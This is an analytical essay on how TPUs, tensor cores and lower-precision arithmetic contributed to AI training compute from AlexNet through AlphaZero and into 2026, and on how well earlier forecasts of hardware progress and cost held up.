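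The first TPU suited this work in other ways too. A finished network's weights do not change during a game, so the chip's 8-bit integers were precise enough. Separate games need no communication, so the lack of fast links to other TPUs did not matter. The chip's slow memory mattered little because the network was convolutional. AlphaGo Zero's search evaluated positions in batches of eight. The TPU came closest to its peak speed on CNN0, which was probably an AlphaGo network and also used batches of eight.

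Google's measurements on CNN0 also allow a rough estimate of how much time the TPUs saved. On that network a TPU was 25 times as fast as one die of Nvidia's K80, the GPU in Google's data centres at the time. If the same ratio holds for AlphaZero, 5,000 K80 dies would have taken more than nine days for chess instead of nine hours, and about 11 months for Go instead of 13 days. Newer GPUs would have narrowed the gap. In *Science*, Silver and colleagues describe the first TPU as roughly as fast at inference as Nvidia's Titan V. That card used the same chip as the V100 and went on sale in December 2017, the month the first AlphaZero paper appeared. So the TPU gave DeepMind a lead of perhaps two years in this kind of research.

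Few others could have repeated the AlphaZero experiment quickly. Daylen Yang, who contributes to the chess program Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs". Playing took much less hardware than learning. AlphaZero used four TPUs in its match against Stockfish, which ran on 44 CPU cores, and it still won with only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

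### AlexNet and AlphaZero, factor by factor

The papers describe AlphaZero's hardware in enough detail to work out where its computing power came from. The table compares AlexNet with the 13-day Go run, leaving out the second-generation TPUs, which provided less than 1% of the total peak speed. The last column gives the number of doublings needed to reach each ratio. Because the ratios multiply together, their doublings add up, which shows how much each factor contributed.

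| Factor | AlexNet, 2012 | AlphaZero in Go | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed per chip | 1.58 trillion operations per second | 92 trillion operations per second | 58 | 5.9 |
| Number of chips | 2 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 11.3 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 13 days | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All three | | | 340,000 | 18.4 |

The larger number of chips accounts for 61% of the doublings, faster chips for 32% and longer training for 7%. The result is close to OpenAI's 300,000, partly by coincidence, because OpenAI's figure was for AlphaGo Zero.

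The table assumes that both systems reached the same share of their peak speed, but AlexNet's GPUs probably reached about 33%, while the TPU reached 93% on CNN0. If AlphaZero also reached 93%, the total is 2.8 times higher, or nearly a million. By the same calculation, the 34-hour Go run used about 100,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, and the chess run about 28,000 times. The number of chips is the largest factor in each of these calculations, which supports OpenAI's judgement about the main cause.

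Part of the 58-fold gain in speed per chip would have come without any special effort. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the 32-bit speed of the chips used for machine learning doubled every 2.3 years. Over the five years between AlexNet and AlphaZero, that makes a factor of about 4.5:

$$2^{5/2.3}\approx 4.5,\qquad \frac{58}{4.5}\approx 13$$

The remaining factor of 13 came from specialisation, meaning 8-bit numbers and a chip built around one large matrix unit. That is 3.7 of the 18.4 doublings, or about a fifth of the growth. If AlphaZero had used 5,000 ordinary 2017 chips instead of the TPUs, it would still have had about 26,000 times the computation of AlexNet.

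This split treats one 8-bit operation as equal to one 32-bit operation. That is reasonable for playing games, since a trained network gives nearly the same answers in either format, but not for training. AlexNet's two GPUs adjusted the network's weights in 32-bit arithmetic, which no number of first-generation TPUs could have done. Counting the bits that go through the multipliers instead of the operations would reduce the factor of 58 to about 15. Neither measure suits every purpose, so specialisation probably contributed less to AI training as a whole than these figures suggest.

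### How much smaller numbers gained on average

AlphaZero is an extreme case, but Epoch AI's hardware study shows that chips other than the TPU also made gains of this size. The study covers 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, mostly Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and compares each chip's peak speed in smaller number formats with its peak in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. "Tensor" means the chip uses dedicated matrix units, such as Nvidia's tensor cores.

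| Format | Average speed, ordinary 32-bit = 1 | Equivalent in years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format | about 5 | 5 |
| 16-bit floating point, tensor | about 8 | 7 |
| 8-bit integer, tensor | about 13 | 9 |
| 4-bit integer, tensor | about 18 | 10 |

The last column is calculated from the doubling time of 2.3 years. Adding 16-bit matrix units to a GPU raised its peak speed as much as seven years of ordinary progress would have. The 16-bit gain matters most for training, because most networks could be trained well in that format by late 2017, while 8-bit integers were mainly useful for inference. The study's figure of 13 for 8-bit integers matches the TPU's figure in the calculation above partly by luck, since the TPU had no 32-bit mode to compare with.

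Comparisons within one chip can exaggerate the benefit of smaller number formats. A designer who expects customers to use 16-bit numbers will give less of the chip to 32-bit arithmetic, which widens the gap in speed between the two. On Nvidia's H100 of 2022, 16-bit matrix arithmetic was 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and 8-bit arithmetic was 30 times as fast. The averages also come from only eight chips for the 16-bit format and ten for the 8-bit one. They are based on peak speeds, and training typically reaches between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak.

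Memory improved more slowly than arithmetic, with capacity doubling only about every 4 years and bandwidth about every 4.1. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers lets memory deliver four times as many numbers per second. But if the switch also makes a chip's arithmetic 13 times as fast, the chip has to do about three times as many calculations with each number it fetches to keep its arithmetic units fully used. This was easy for AlphaZero's convolutional network but hard for many other networks.

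The chips used for machine learning improved in 32-bit speed at nearly the same rate as about 1,900 other GPUs. This suggests that demand for AI did not speed up ordinary hardware progress before 2023. It did lead chipmakers to add smaller number formats and matrix units.

### Large models without the new chips

In 2016 Google researchers showed how far one could get with ordinary GPUs. They built a program that searched for good network designs by training 12,800 small networks, which took 28 days on 800 of Nvidia's K40 GPUs. The K40 dated from 2013 and had neither tensor cores nor fast 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI estimates the total at 22 to 31 petaflop/s-days, roughly 4,000 to 5,500 times as much as AlexNet. The higher figure follows from the hardware and the training time:

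$$\underbrace{400}_{\text{chips}}\times\underbrace{2.7}_{\text{speed per chip}}\times\underbrace{5.1}_{\text{time}}\approx 5{,}500$$

Google's translation system of the same year, also trained on GPUs (96 K80s), had the largest training run before 2018 in Epoch AI's list, at 6.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. This estimate is much less certain, because it includes a factor of 32 that OpenAI guessed to account for the larger amount of data used for the public version. Even so, apart from self-play, the largest known training runs of 2016 and 2017 were possible without TPUs or tensor cores.

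The transformer, the most influential network of 2017, needed far less computing than AlphaGo Zero. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained the first transformers on a single machine with eight P100 GPUs. The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one 3.5 days. OpenAI estimated that the larger version took 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, about 15 times as much as AlexNet but only about a 20,000th as much as AlphaGo Zero. Vaswani and colleagues' estimate is three times as high because they assumed that the GPUs ran near their peak speed, while OpenAI assumed a third of it.

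The P100 had some features for neural networks, including fast 16-bit arithmetic, but Vaswani and colleagues' estimate implies that they used 32-bit numbers. In that format, the P100 was 6.7 times as fast as each of AlexNet's GPUs. At the ordinary doubling time of 2.3 years, it would have been about 5 times as fast, so specialisation contributed little. Any laboratory that could afford a DGX-1 server could have trained the first transformer without TPUs, because the server had the same eight GPUs.

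The transformer saved more computation than a new chip would have. It scored 41.8 for English-to-French translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best previous result, 41.3, came from a group of convolutional networks that took about 50 times as much computation to train. For English to German, the transformer scored 28.4, at least 2 points more than any earlier system, including a group of recurrent networks that took about eight times as much computation to train.

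The transformer needed parallel hardware to process all the words of a text at once, but GPUs already had thousands of cores, so researchers could show that it worked well without tensor cores or TPUs. Companies needed the new hardware later, when they made transformers thousands of times as large. By Epoch AI's figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 40,000 times as much compute as training the original transformer.

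### Better chips and more chips since 2018

Dedicated chips became the normal hardware for large models after 2017, and growth in training compute came from a more even mix of sources. According to Epoch AI, chip speed for the largest models has risen by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2018, the number of chips by 1.7 and training time by 1.5. Measured in doublings, faster chips account for about 27% of the growth in compute, more chips for 40% and longer training for 33%. A separate Epoch AI analysis also attributes about a third to longer training.

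Between AlexNet and AlphaZero, speed per chip grew by a factor of 2.2 a year and the number of chips by a factor of 4.5. Both rates were higher than they have been since, as expected when the comparison begins with two graphics cards and ends with thousands of TPUs. In Epoch AI's data, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year if the period begins in 2017, and 1.4 if it begins in 2018. The switch to tensor cores and TPUs would explain the difference, since it raised speed once and then became the baseline for later chips.

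The number of chips still matters more than the speed of each one. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled from one quarter to the next, so the average chip was about 20% faster. Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

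The growth in the "number of chips" column came from faster links between chips as well as from money. Training on thousands of chips works only if they can exchange corrections quickly, and the links in TPU v2 and Nvidia's NVLink made that possible. OpenAI named faster links, TPUs and new training methods as reasons the limits on parallel training had risen so much by 2017. According to Epoch AI, each H100 can exchange data over NVLink seven times as fast as over PCIe, the standard connection. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model, on 6,144 TPUs. A company with the same budget but no fast links would have had to use fewer chips or leave many idle.

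Price has a similar effect. If a new chip does the same work for half the money, a laboratory can buy twice as many. An estimate based on the number and speed of chips then attributes the gain to "more chips", although better design made them cheaper. Better hardware therefore contributed more than the 27% for speed alone, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Cheaper experiments

Training compute covers only the final run, and researchers usually do many others first. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports that its experiments on translation between English and Czech took about four years of GPU time. The best model trained for eight days on eight GPUs, or 64 GPU-days, which is less than a twentieth of the total. Running all the experiments on eight GPUs would take six months. Chips that trained the networks twice as fast would have cut that to three months, or allowed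 twice as many experiments in the same time.

If AlphaZero's chess training takes nine hours, researchers can change a setting in the evening and see the result the next morning. If it takes nine days, they can try only about three changes a month. A threefold gain like the V100's could speed up research even if the final model stayed the same size.

The chips' effect on how quickly new ideas arrived is much harder to establish. Papers rarely report failed experiments or other runs before the final one, so Epoch AI counts only final runs. More experiments also bring diminishing returns if researchers try the most promising ideas first. And faster chips don't speed up thinking of ideas, writing programs or interpreting results.

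Even converting known work from one chip to another is difficult. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) equates an automated search for better transformer designs that took 32,623 hours on a TPU with 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100s, which implies that one TPU did the work of 67 P100s. But the peak speed of a TPU v2 chip was only about four times that of a P100 in 32-bit arithmetic, and even a four-chip module's was only 17 times. The conversion must therefore have mixed different measurements.

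The study's figures for Google's language model BERT have the same problem. The smaller version took four days to train on 16 TPU chips, and Nvidia reported training a BERT model in 3.3 days on 64 V100s, but Nvidia's was probably a larger version. If the two models were the same size, each TPU chip would have been more than three times as fast as a V100, whereas the V100 was almost twice as fast as TPU v2 in the MLPerf benchmark.

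### Cheaper deployment

The other indirect effect came from chips bought to serve customers. In 2018 OpenAI noted that companies still used most of their neural-network computing for inference. They could therefore afford far more chips than they would have bought for training alone, and could switch some of them to training. The clearest early example is AlphaZero, a research project that would hardly have justified designing a chip. DeepMind was able to use 5,000 first-generation TPUs for it because Google had already designed them for its everyday services.

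Cheap inference can also help fund later training, because a company that spends less on each answer can offer its product to more people, earn more and put the money into a larger model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending that much would have been hard without a product that customers could afford to use heavily.

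Nobody can say how much of that money existed because of dedicated chips. Investors supplied much of the industry's funding, based on expected capabilities as well as current sales. Lower costs also lead people to use AI more, so a company's total bill can rise even as each answer becomes cheaper. A proper estimate would require knowing how many products companies would have abandoned, or how much less people would have used them, if inference had remained as expensive as it was on 2015 chips.

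Peak speed is also a poor measure of inference performance, which memory often limits. Epoch AI calculated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the peak 8-bit speed of all installed chips had grown 2.6-fold.

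## What forecasters expected of the new chips, and what happened

Before Google announced the TPU, forecasters had no agreed way to account for faster chips. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) complained that people who predicted mass unemployment or runaway machine intelligence rarely spelled out the theories of AI progress behind their predictions. He wanted models to treat hardware as a separate variable, with its own uncertainty, and he described four ways it interacts with software. Faster chips let an existing algorithm achieve better results, for example with a larger network. Better software lets a program use more chips at once. Better chips or better software can complete the same task in less time. Finally, faster chips let researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms.

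The chips of 2016 and 2017 provided examples of all four, from AlphaGo's deeper search to training across a whole pod. But Brundage did not say how large each effect was. He cited one estimate, from a 2013 study by Katja Grace, that in several fields better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware. He also did not treat spending on chips as a separate factor, though since 2018 growth in the number of chips has contributed more to training compute than gains in their speed.

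### What researchers thought hardware was worth

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 responded, between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Google announced the TPU on 18 May, during the survey, but this probably made little difference because the question about hardware concerned the previous ten years.

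The paper mentions that question but does not give the answers, which are on AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a web page from the group that ran the survey. Researchers read that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and estimated how much less progress AI would have made if it had fallen only by a factor of 5. Four similar questions dealt with other causes of progress, and each researcher who reached this part of the survey received three of the five at random.

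| Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of lost progress | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

A 20-fold fall in cost is 4.3 halvings and a 5-fold fall is 2.3, which is 46% fewer. The median answer therefore fits the rule that each halving of the cost produces the same amount of progress. By this rule, a chip that suddenly made computing ten times cheaper would equal almost eight years of hardware progress.

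That may read too much into the answers of 64 people. The question offered 75% and 20% as sample answers, and 50% is about halfway between them. The five medians also add up to 210%, so they cannot be shares of the credit. The factors overlap, since more funding, for instance, pays for both hardware and researchers.

The premise was doubtful too. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), computing power per dollar had grown tenfold every four years over the long run, but recently only every 10 to 16 years. A 5-fold improvement in ten years is equivalent to a tenfold improvement in about 14, so the slow progress that researchers had to imagine was close to what AI Impacts thought had happened for most of that decade.

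Other experts gave hardware more or less weight, partly because they were asked different questions. In an earlier poll of 170 experts on the website PT-AI, 37% selected faster hardware from a list of research approaches, and 48% selected cognitive science. *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (jefftk, 2017) reports that an unnamed researcher at a large industrial laboratory thought hardware and data were almost the only constraints. The researcher thought people in the mid-1950s would have caught up with modern AI in 10 to 20 years if they had had the hardware and data of 2017.

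### Google's seven years

In May 2016, Jouppi made the more testable claim that the TPU's tenfold gain in performance per watt was equivalent to three generations of Moore's law, or about seven years of progress. The chip entered service in 2015, so if he was right, GPUs should have needed until about 2022 to catch up.

The table compares the first TPU with three Nvidia GPUs for inference. The last two columns show the roofline model's results for MLP0, one of Google's most heavily used networks, with batches of 200 and 16 examples.

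| Chip | Year | Peak 8-bit speed (TOPS) | Rated power (watts) | TOPS per watt | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | MLP0 limit, batch of 200 (TOPS) | MLP0 limit, batch of 16 (TOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU | 2015 | 92 | 75 | 1.23 | 34 | 13.6 | 1.1 |
| P40 | 2016 | 47 | 250 | 0.19 | 346 | 47 | 11 |
| P4 | 2016 | 22 | 75 | 0.29 | 192 | 22 | 6 |
| T4 | 2018 | 130 | 70 | 1.86 | 320 | 128 | 10 |

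In September 2018 Nvidia announced the T4, its first GPU to exceed the TPU's peak speed per watt. Google's lead by this measure had lasted a little over three years, less than half as long as Jouppi's comparison suggested.

Moore's law was a poor guide because Nvidia did not have to wait for better transistors. It gave the T4 tensor cores that could multiply 8-bit integers, and these provided most of the gain. On its ordinary cores, in 32-bit arithmetic, the T4 reached only 8.1 TFLOPS, or 0.12 per watt, a tenth of the TPU's figure. Even Nvidia's L4, a 72-watt card from 2023, reaches only about 0.4 TFLOPS per watt in 32-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit operation is less work than a 32-bit one, but both Nvidia chips could run trained networks with either. The estimate of seven years was far too long for a competitor who could add special circuits for neural networks, though it was, if anything, too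 short for a chip without them.

The date is different if the chips are compared by delivered speed, because memory kept the TPU far below its peak on most of Google's networks. On MLP0, the TPU reached 12.3 TOPS. The P4 used the same 75 watts and had more than five times the memory bandwidth, so in theory it could match that speed with batches of 32. It is unknown whether the P4 could return such batches within Google's 7-millisecond limit, but the much older K80 could return batches of 16, so 32 seems plausible. In that case, the TPU's lead on this network ended in September 2016, about 16 months after it entered service. If the P4 could handle only 16 examples in time, it was about half as fast as the TPU.

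The comparison is much clearer on CNN0, which was probably AlphaGo's network. The TPU delivered 86 TOPS on it, almost four times the P4's theoretical maximum, so no Nvidia GPU could have matched it per watt before the T4. Google's lead therefore lasted between one and a half and three and a half years, depending on the network and on response times that nobody published.

### How long could anyone pay for the growth?

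OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) rounded this to 3.5 months, or tenfold growth in slightly less than a year. The price of a given amount of computation was falling only tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, almost as fast as the compute it used.

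He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment at the time, at about $10 million, based on a reported hardware cost of up to $35 million and on Google's rental prices for TPUs. For the most that a company could spend on one experiment, he took $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he took $200 billion, or 1% of the country's annual output, as in the Manhattan Project. The time until costs reached a limit was then

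$$\text{years left}=\text{years per tenfold rise}\times\log_{10}\frac{\text{largest possible budget}}{\$10\text{ million}}$$

| Case | Tenfold steps | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| US government, $200 billion | 4.3 | 4.9 to 6.0 |
| Extra time if new hardware is 1,000 times cheaper | 3 | 3.4 to 4.2 |

Carey included the last row to answer anyone who expected specialised chips to keep the trend going. A thousandfold improvement beyond the normal fall in prices is only three tenfold steps, and the trend would use up each step in little more than a year. Carey added the time for all three steps to the government's six years to get the upper end of his overall range, which was 3.5 to 10 years.

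In his formula, Carey mistakenly subtracted the yearly fall in prices from the number of years per tenfold rise in compute, instead of from the number of tenfold rises per year. The corrected figures are 1.05 and 1.28 years per tenfold rise in cost, which shorten all his limits by less than a tenth and leave his argument intact.

The trend ended much sooner, long before anyone ran out of money. GPT-3, the most expensive model of 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice Carey's figure of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. At the growth rate OpenAI had estimated, the largest experiment would have grown more than 500-fold in the 32 months between them. Growth fell short partly because OpenAI had overestimated the rate from the start. Carey had warned that his figures were upper bounds and that growth might stop earlier. He also doubted a prediction by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who told a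 US House committee that the trend would continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, and cost roughly half a billion dollars, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Under Carey's trend, the largest run would have been more than twice that size by early 2022. Carey also calculated that simulating a human brain for 18 years, at a middling level of detail, would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. Grok 4 came close to that figure more than three years after the trend would have passed it.

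The size of the largest training runs in late 2026 can be estimated only roughly. If they have kept growing at the long-term average of 4.4 times a year, they are now about eight times as large as Grok 4's. With cheaper chips taken into account, such a run would cost a little over $2 billion, about a tenth of Carey's limit for a company. Companies' total computing budgets, however, have grown well past that limit. At the rate of its third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, would spend almost $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, although this also pays for experiments and for serving customers.

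Slower growth also makes better chips more valuable than in Carey's calculation. If compute grows 4.4-fold a year and its price falls at the recent rate, costs rise tenfold about every 2.1 years. Hardware 1,000 times cheaper would then delay reaching a spending limit by more than six years. On the same assumptions, the cost of a run would grow from $2 billion to Carey's $200 billion in just over four years.

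*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares later predictions by participants in a forecasting tournament with those of the researcher Ajeya Cotra. It finds that both had already been wrong about computing power per dollar, and that the participants had also been wrong about the cost of the most expensive training run.

### Who can build AI

Hwang asked in 2018 who would benefit from specialised chips, and expected them to separate training from inference geographically. Training would stay in a few large data centres because it needed so much computing power and energy. Inference would spread to phones, cameras and other devices, where low-power chips could work without a network connection.

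Hwang was right about training and half right about inference. Nearly every new phone has a neural engine, but the largest language models are far too big to run on one. They run in data centres, which is why Google now makes a separate TPU for inference. Hwang hoped that people could keep their data on their own devices, and this has come true mainly for small tasks, such as unlocking a phone with a face.

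Hwang also worried that chips with a trained network wired into their circuits would be hard to fix. If such a network turned out to discriminate against some users, the manufacturer would have to replace the chip. This has not become a common problem because TPUs, GPUs and phone accelerators load their weights from memory, so a software update can replace a faulty network.

He thought that computing power would increasingly substitute for data, as it had when AlphaZero learned from games against itself. He expected this to favour companies that already had a lot of computing power, such as Google and Facebook. Google has gained, but partly as a supplier to its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers by raising money and renting other companies' chips. Specialised hardware did not keep newcomers out, though a newcomer would now probably need billions of dollars to reach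 the front.

Hwang left open whether ASICs would displace GPUs. In 2017 Nvidia had 73% of the GPU market, and no large company was mass-producing machine-learning ASICs for sale to the public. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 80% of spending on the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks, according to figures Epoch published in 2026. This share understates the role of ASICs, because Google and Amazon get theirs at close to the cost of production. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for about 5% of the spending but 11% of the computing performance. Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers were too recent to be included.

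Hwang's most accurate prediction was that governments wanting to control AI would concentrate on hardware, because algorithms and data are easy to copy, while advanced chips come from a few large factories. He described Chinese efforts to build a domestic chip industry, including an early investment in Cambricon, and expected the United States to use export controls. Both governments have since intervened heavily in the chip trade, which has hurt Cambricon in some ways and helped it in others.

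One of the Chinese targets he quotes, set by the industry ministry, was a chip by 2020 that reached 128 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and more than 1 TFLOPS per watt. Huawei's Ascend 910 of 2019 reached 256 TFLOPS, double the speed target, but at 310 watts it missed the efficiency target. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 also missed the efficiency target.

### Was specialisation a one-time gain?

A company can replace a general-purpose chip with a specialised one only once. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to measure how specialised chips improve after that. They estimated how much faster newer and more numerous transistors should make each chip, and attributed the rest of its improvement to better design, including better algorithms and software.

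Fuchs and Wentzlaff's clearest example is the ASICs used to mine Bitcoin. Over about three and a half years, the speed of these chips per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for design. The speed of computer games on GPUs rose up to 16-fold, but design contributed at most a factor of 1.6. Most of the gain from specialisation came when miners moved to a new kind of chip, for example from FPGAs to ASICs, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff call a "non-recurring boost". They concluded that accelerators would stop improving soon after transistors did.

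Neural networks were a partial exception. Design had contributed a factor of up to 6 for image networks on FPGAs, and the two researchers wrote in a post on Computer Architecture Today that its contribution was still growing in deep learning. But they projected that such FPGAs would become only 2.1 to 3.4 times faster and 2.7 to 3.5 times more efficient before reaching the wall.

That projection was too low even when Fuchs and Wentzlaff made it. It implied a ceiling of about 3 to 4.6 trillion operations per second, but Microsoft's Brainwave had reached 39.5 trillion on a single FPGA in 2017. Brainwave ran a different type of network, with 8-bit numbers, on a newer FPGA. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had only four years of designs to draw on, all on older FPGAs, and they acknowledged that young fields are harder to predict than mature ones.

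They also assumed that manufacturing would stop improving at the 5-nanometre generation. Many experts expected something similar. *Arch2030* (2016), a research agenda for computer architecture, describes a growing consensus that transistors would stop shrinking within six to nine years, by 2025 at the latest. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of 3-nanometre chips in 2022 and 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. Each generation now brings smaller gains, so manufacturing may still reach a limit, but later than they thought.

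Prices show no sign of it yet. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. It grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then at a rate close to doubling every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but has roughly 200 times the performance. That gives it about 37 times the performance per dollar, which also works out to growth of about 49% a year.

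Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak speed by the number of bits in the format. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so these figures already leave out most of the gain from smaller numbers. Without this correction, a dollar spent on a GB300 buys about 150 times as many operations as one spent on a P100, if the GB300 uses 4-bit numbers and the P100 16-bit ones. The approximate factors are:

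| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with a quarter as many bits | 4 | 2.0 |
| Extra circuits for 4-bit numbers | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Tensor cores, which the P100 lacked | 4 | 2.0 |
| Everything else, after the higher price | 6 | 2.6 |
| Operations per dollar | about 150 | 7.2 |

The second row reflects the GB300's ability to do three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual twice as many. Epoch AI's correction does not remove this advantage. With 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, the GB300 is about 25 times as cost-effective as the P100, rather than 37. Using fewer bits per number accounts for more than a third of the doublings in the table, but only about a ninth of those in Epoch AI's own figure.

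The bonus also affects the trend since 2023, because the GB300 made up more than half of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's fitted trend. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers this to about 30%. These figures are all based on peak speeds, and real gains depend on memory, software and the network.

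Transistor counts support Fuchs and Wentzlaff's main argument. The GB300 has about 208 billion transistors, nearly 14 times as many as the P100, so by Epoch AI's measure its performance per transistor is about 15 times as high. Tensor cores had already raised performance per transistor by a factor of more than 4 in the V100, which came out in 2017, a year after the P100. Over the next eight years it rose by a further factor of about 3.4, including the gain from 4-bit arithmetic. Specialisation therefore continued to help, but much more slowly than at first, and most of the later growth in performance came from more transistors. Nvidia added some of these by joining two large dies in one package, which raises the cost as well as the speed.

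A completely different kind of chip could provide another boost, but spiking chips, the most radical candidates of 2017, have not done so for large models. Smaller number formats can provide only limited further gains. A 4-bit format can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1, and if each halving doubled speed, as it usually does, chips would become at most four times as fast. IBM's TrueNorth already used one-bit outputs in 2014, and its networks needed many more neurons to make up for the lost precision.
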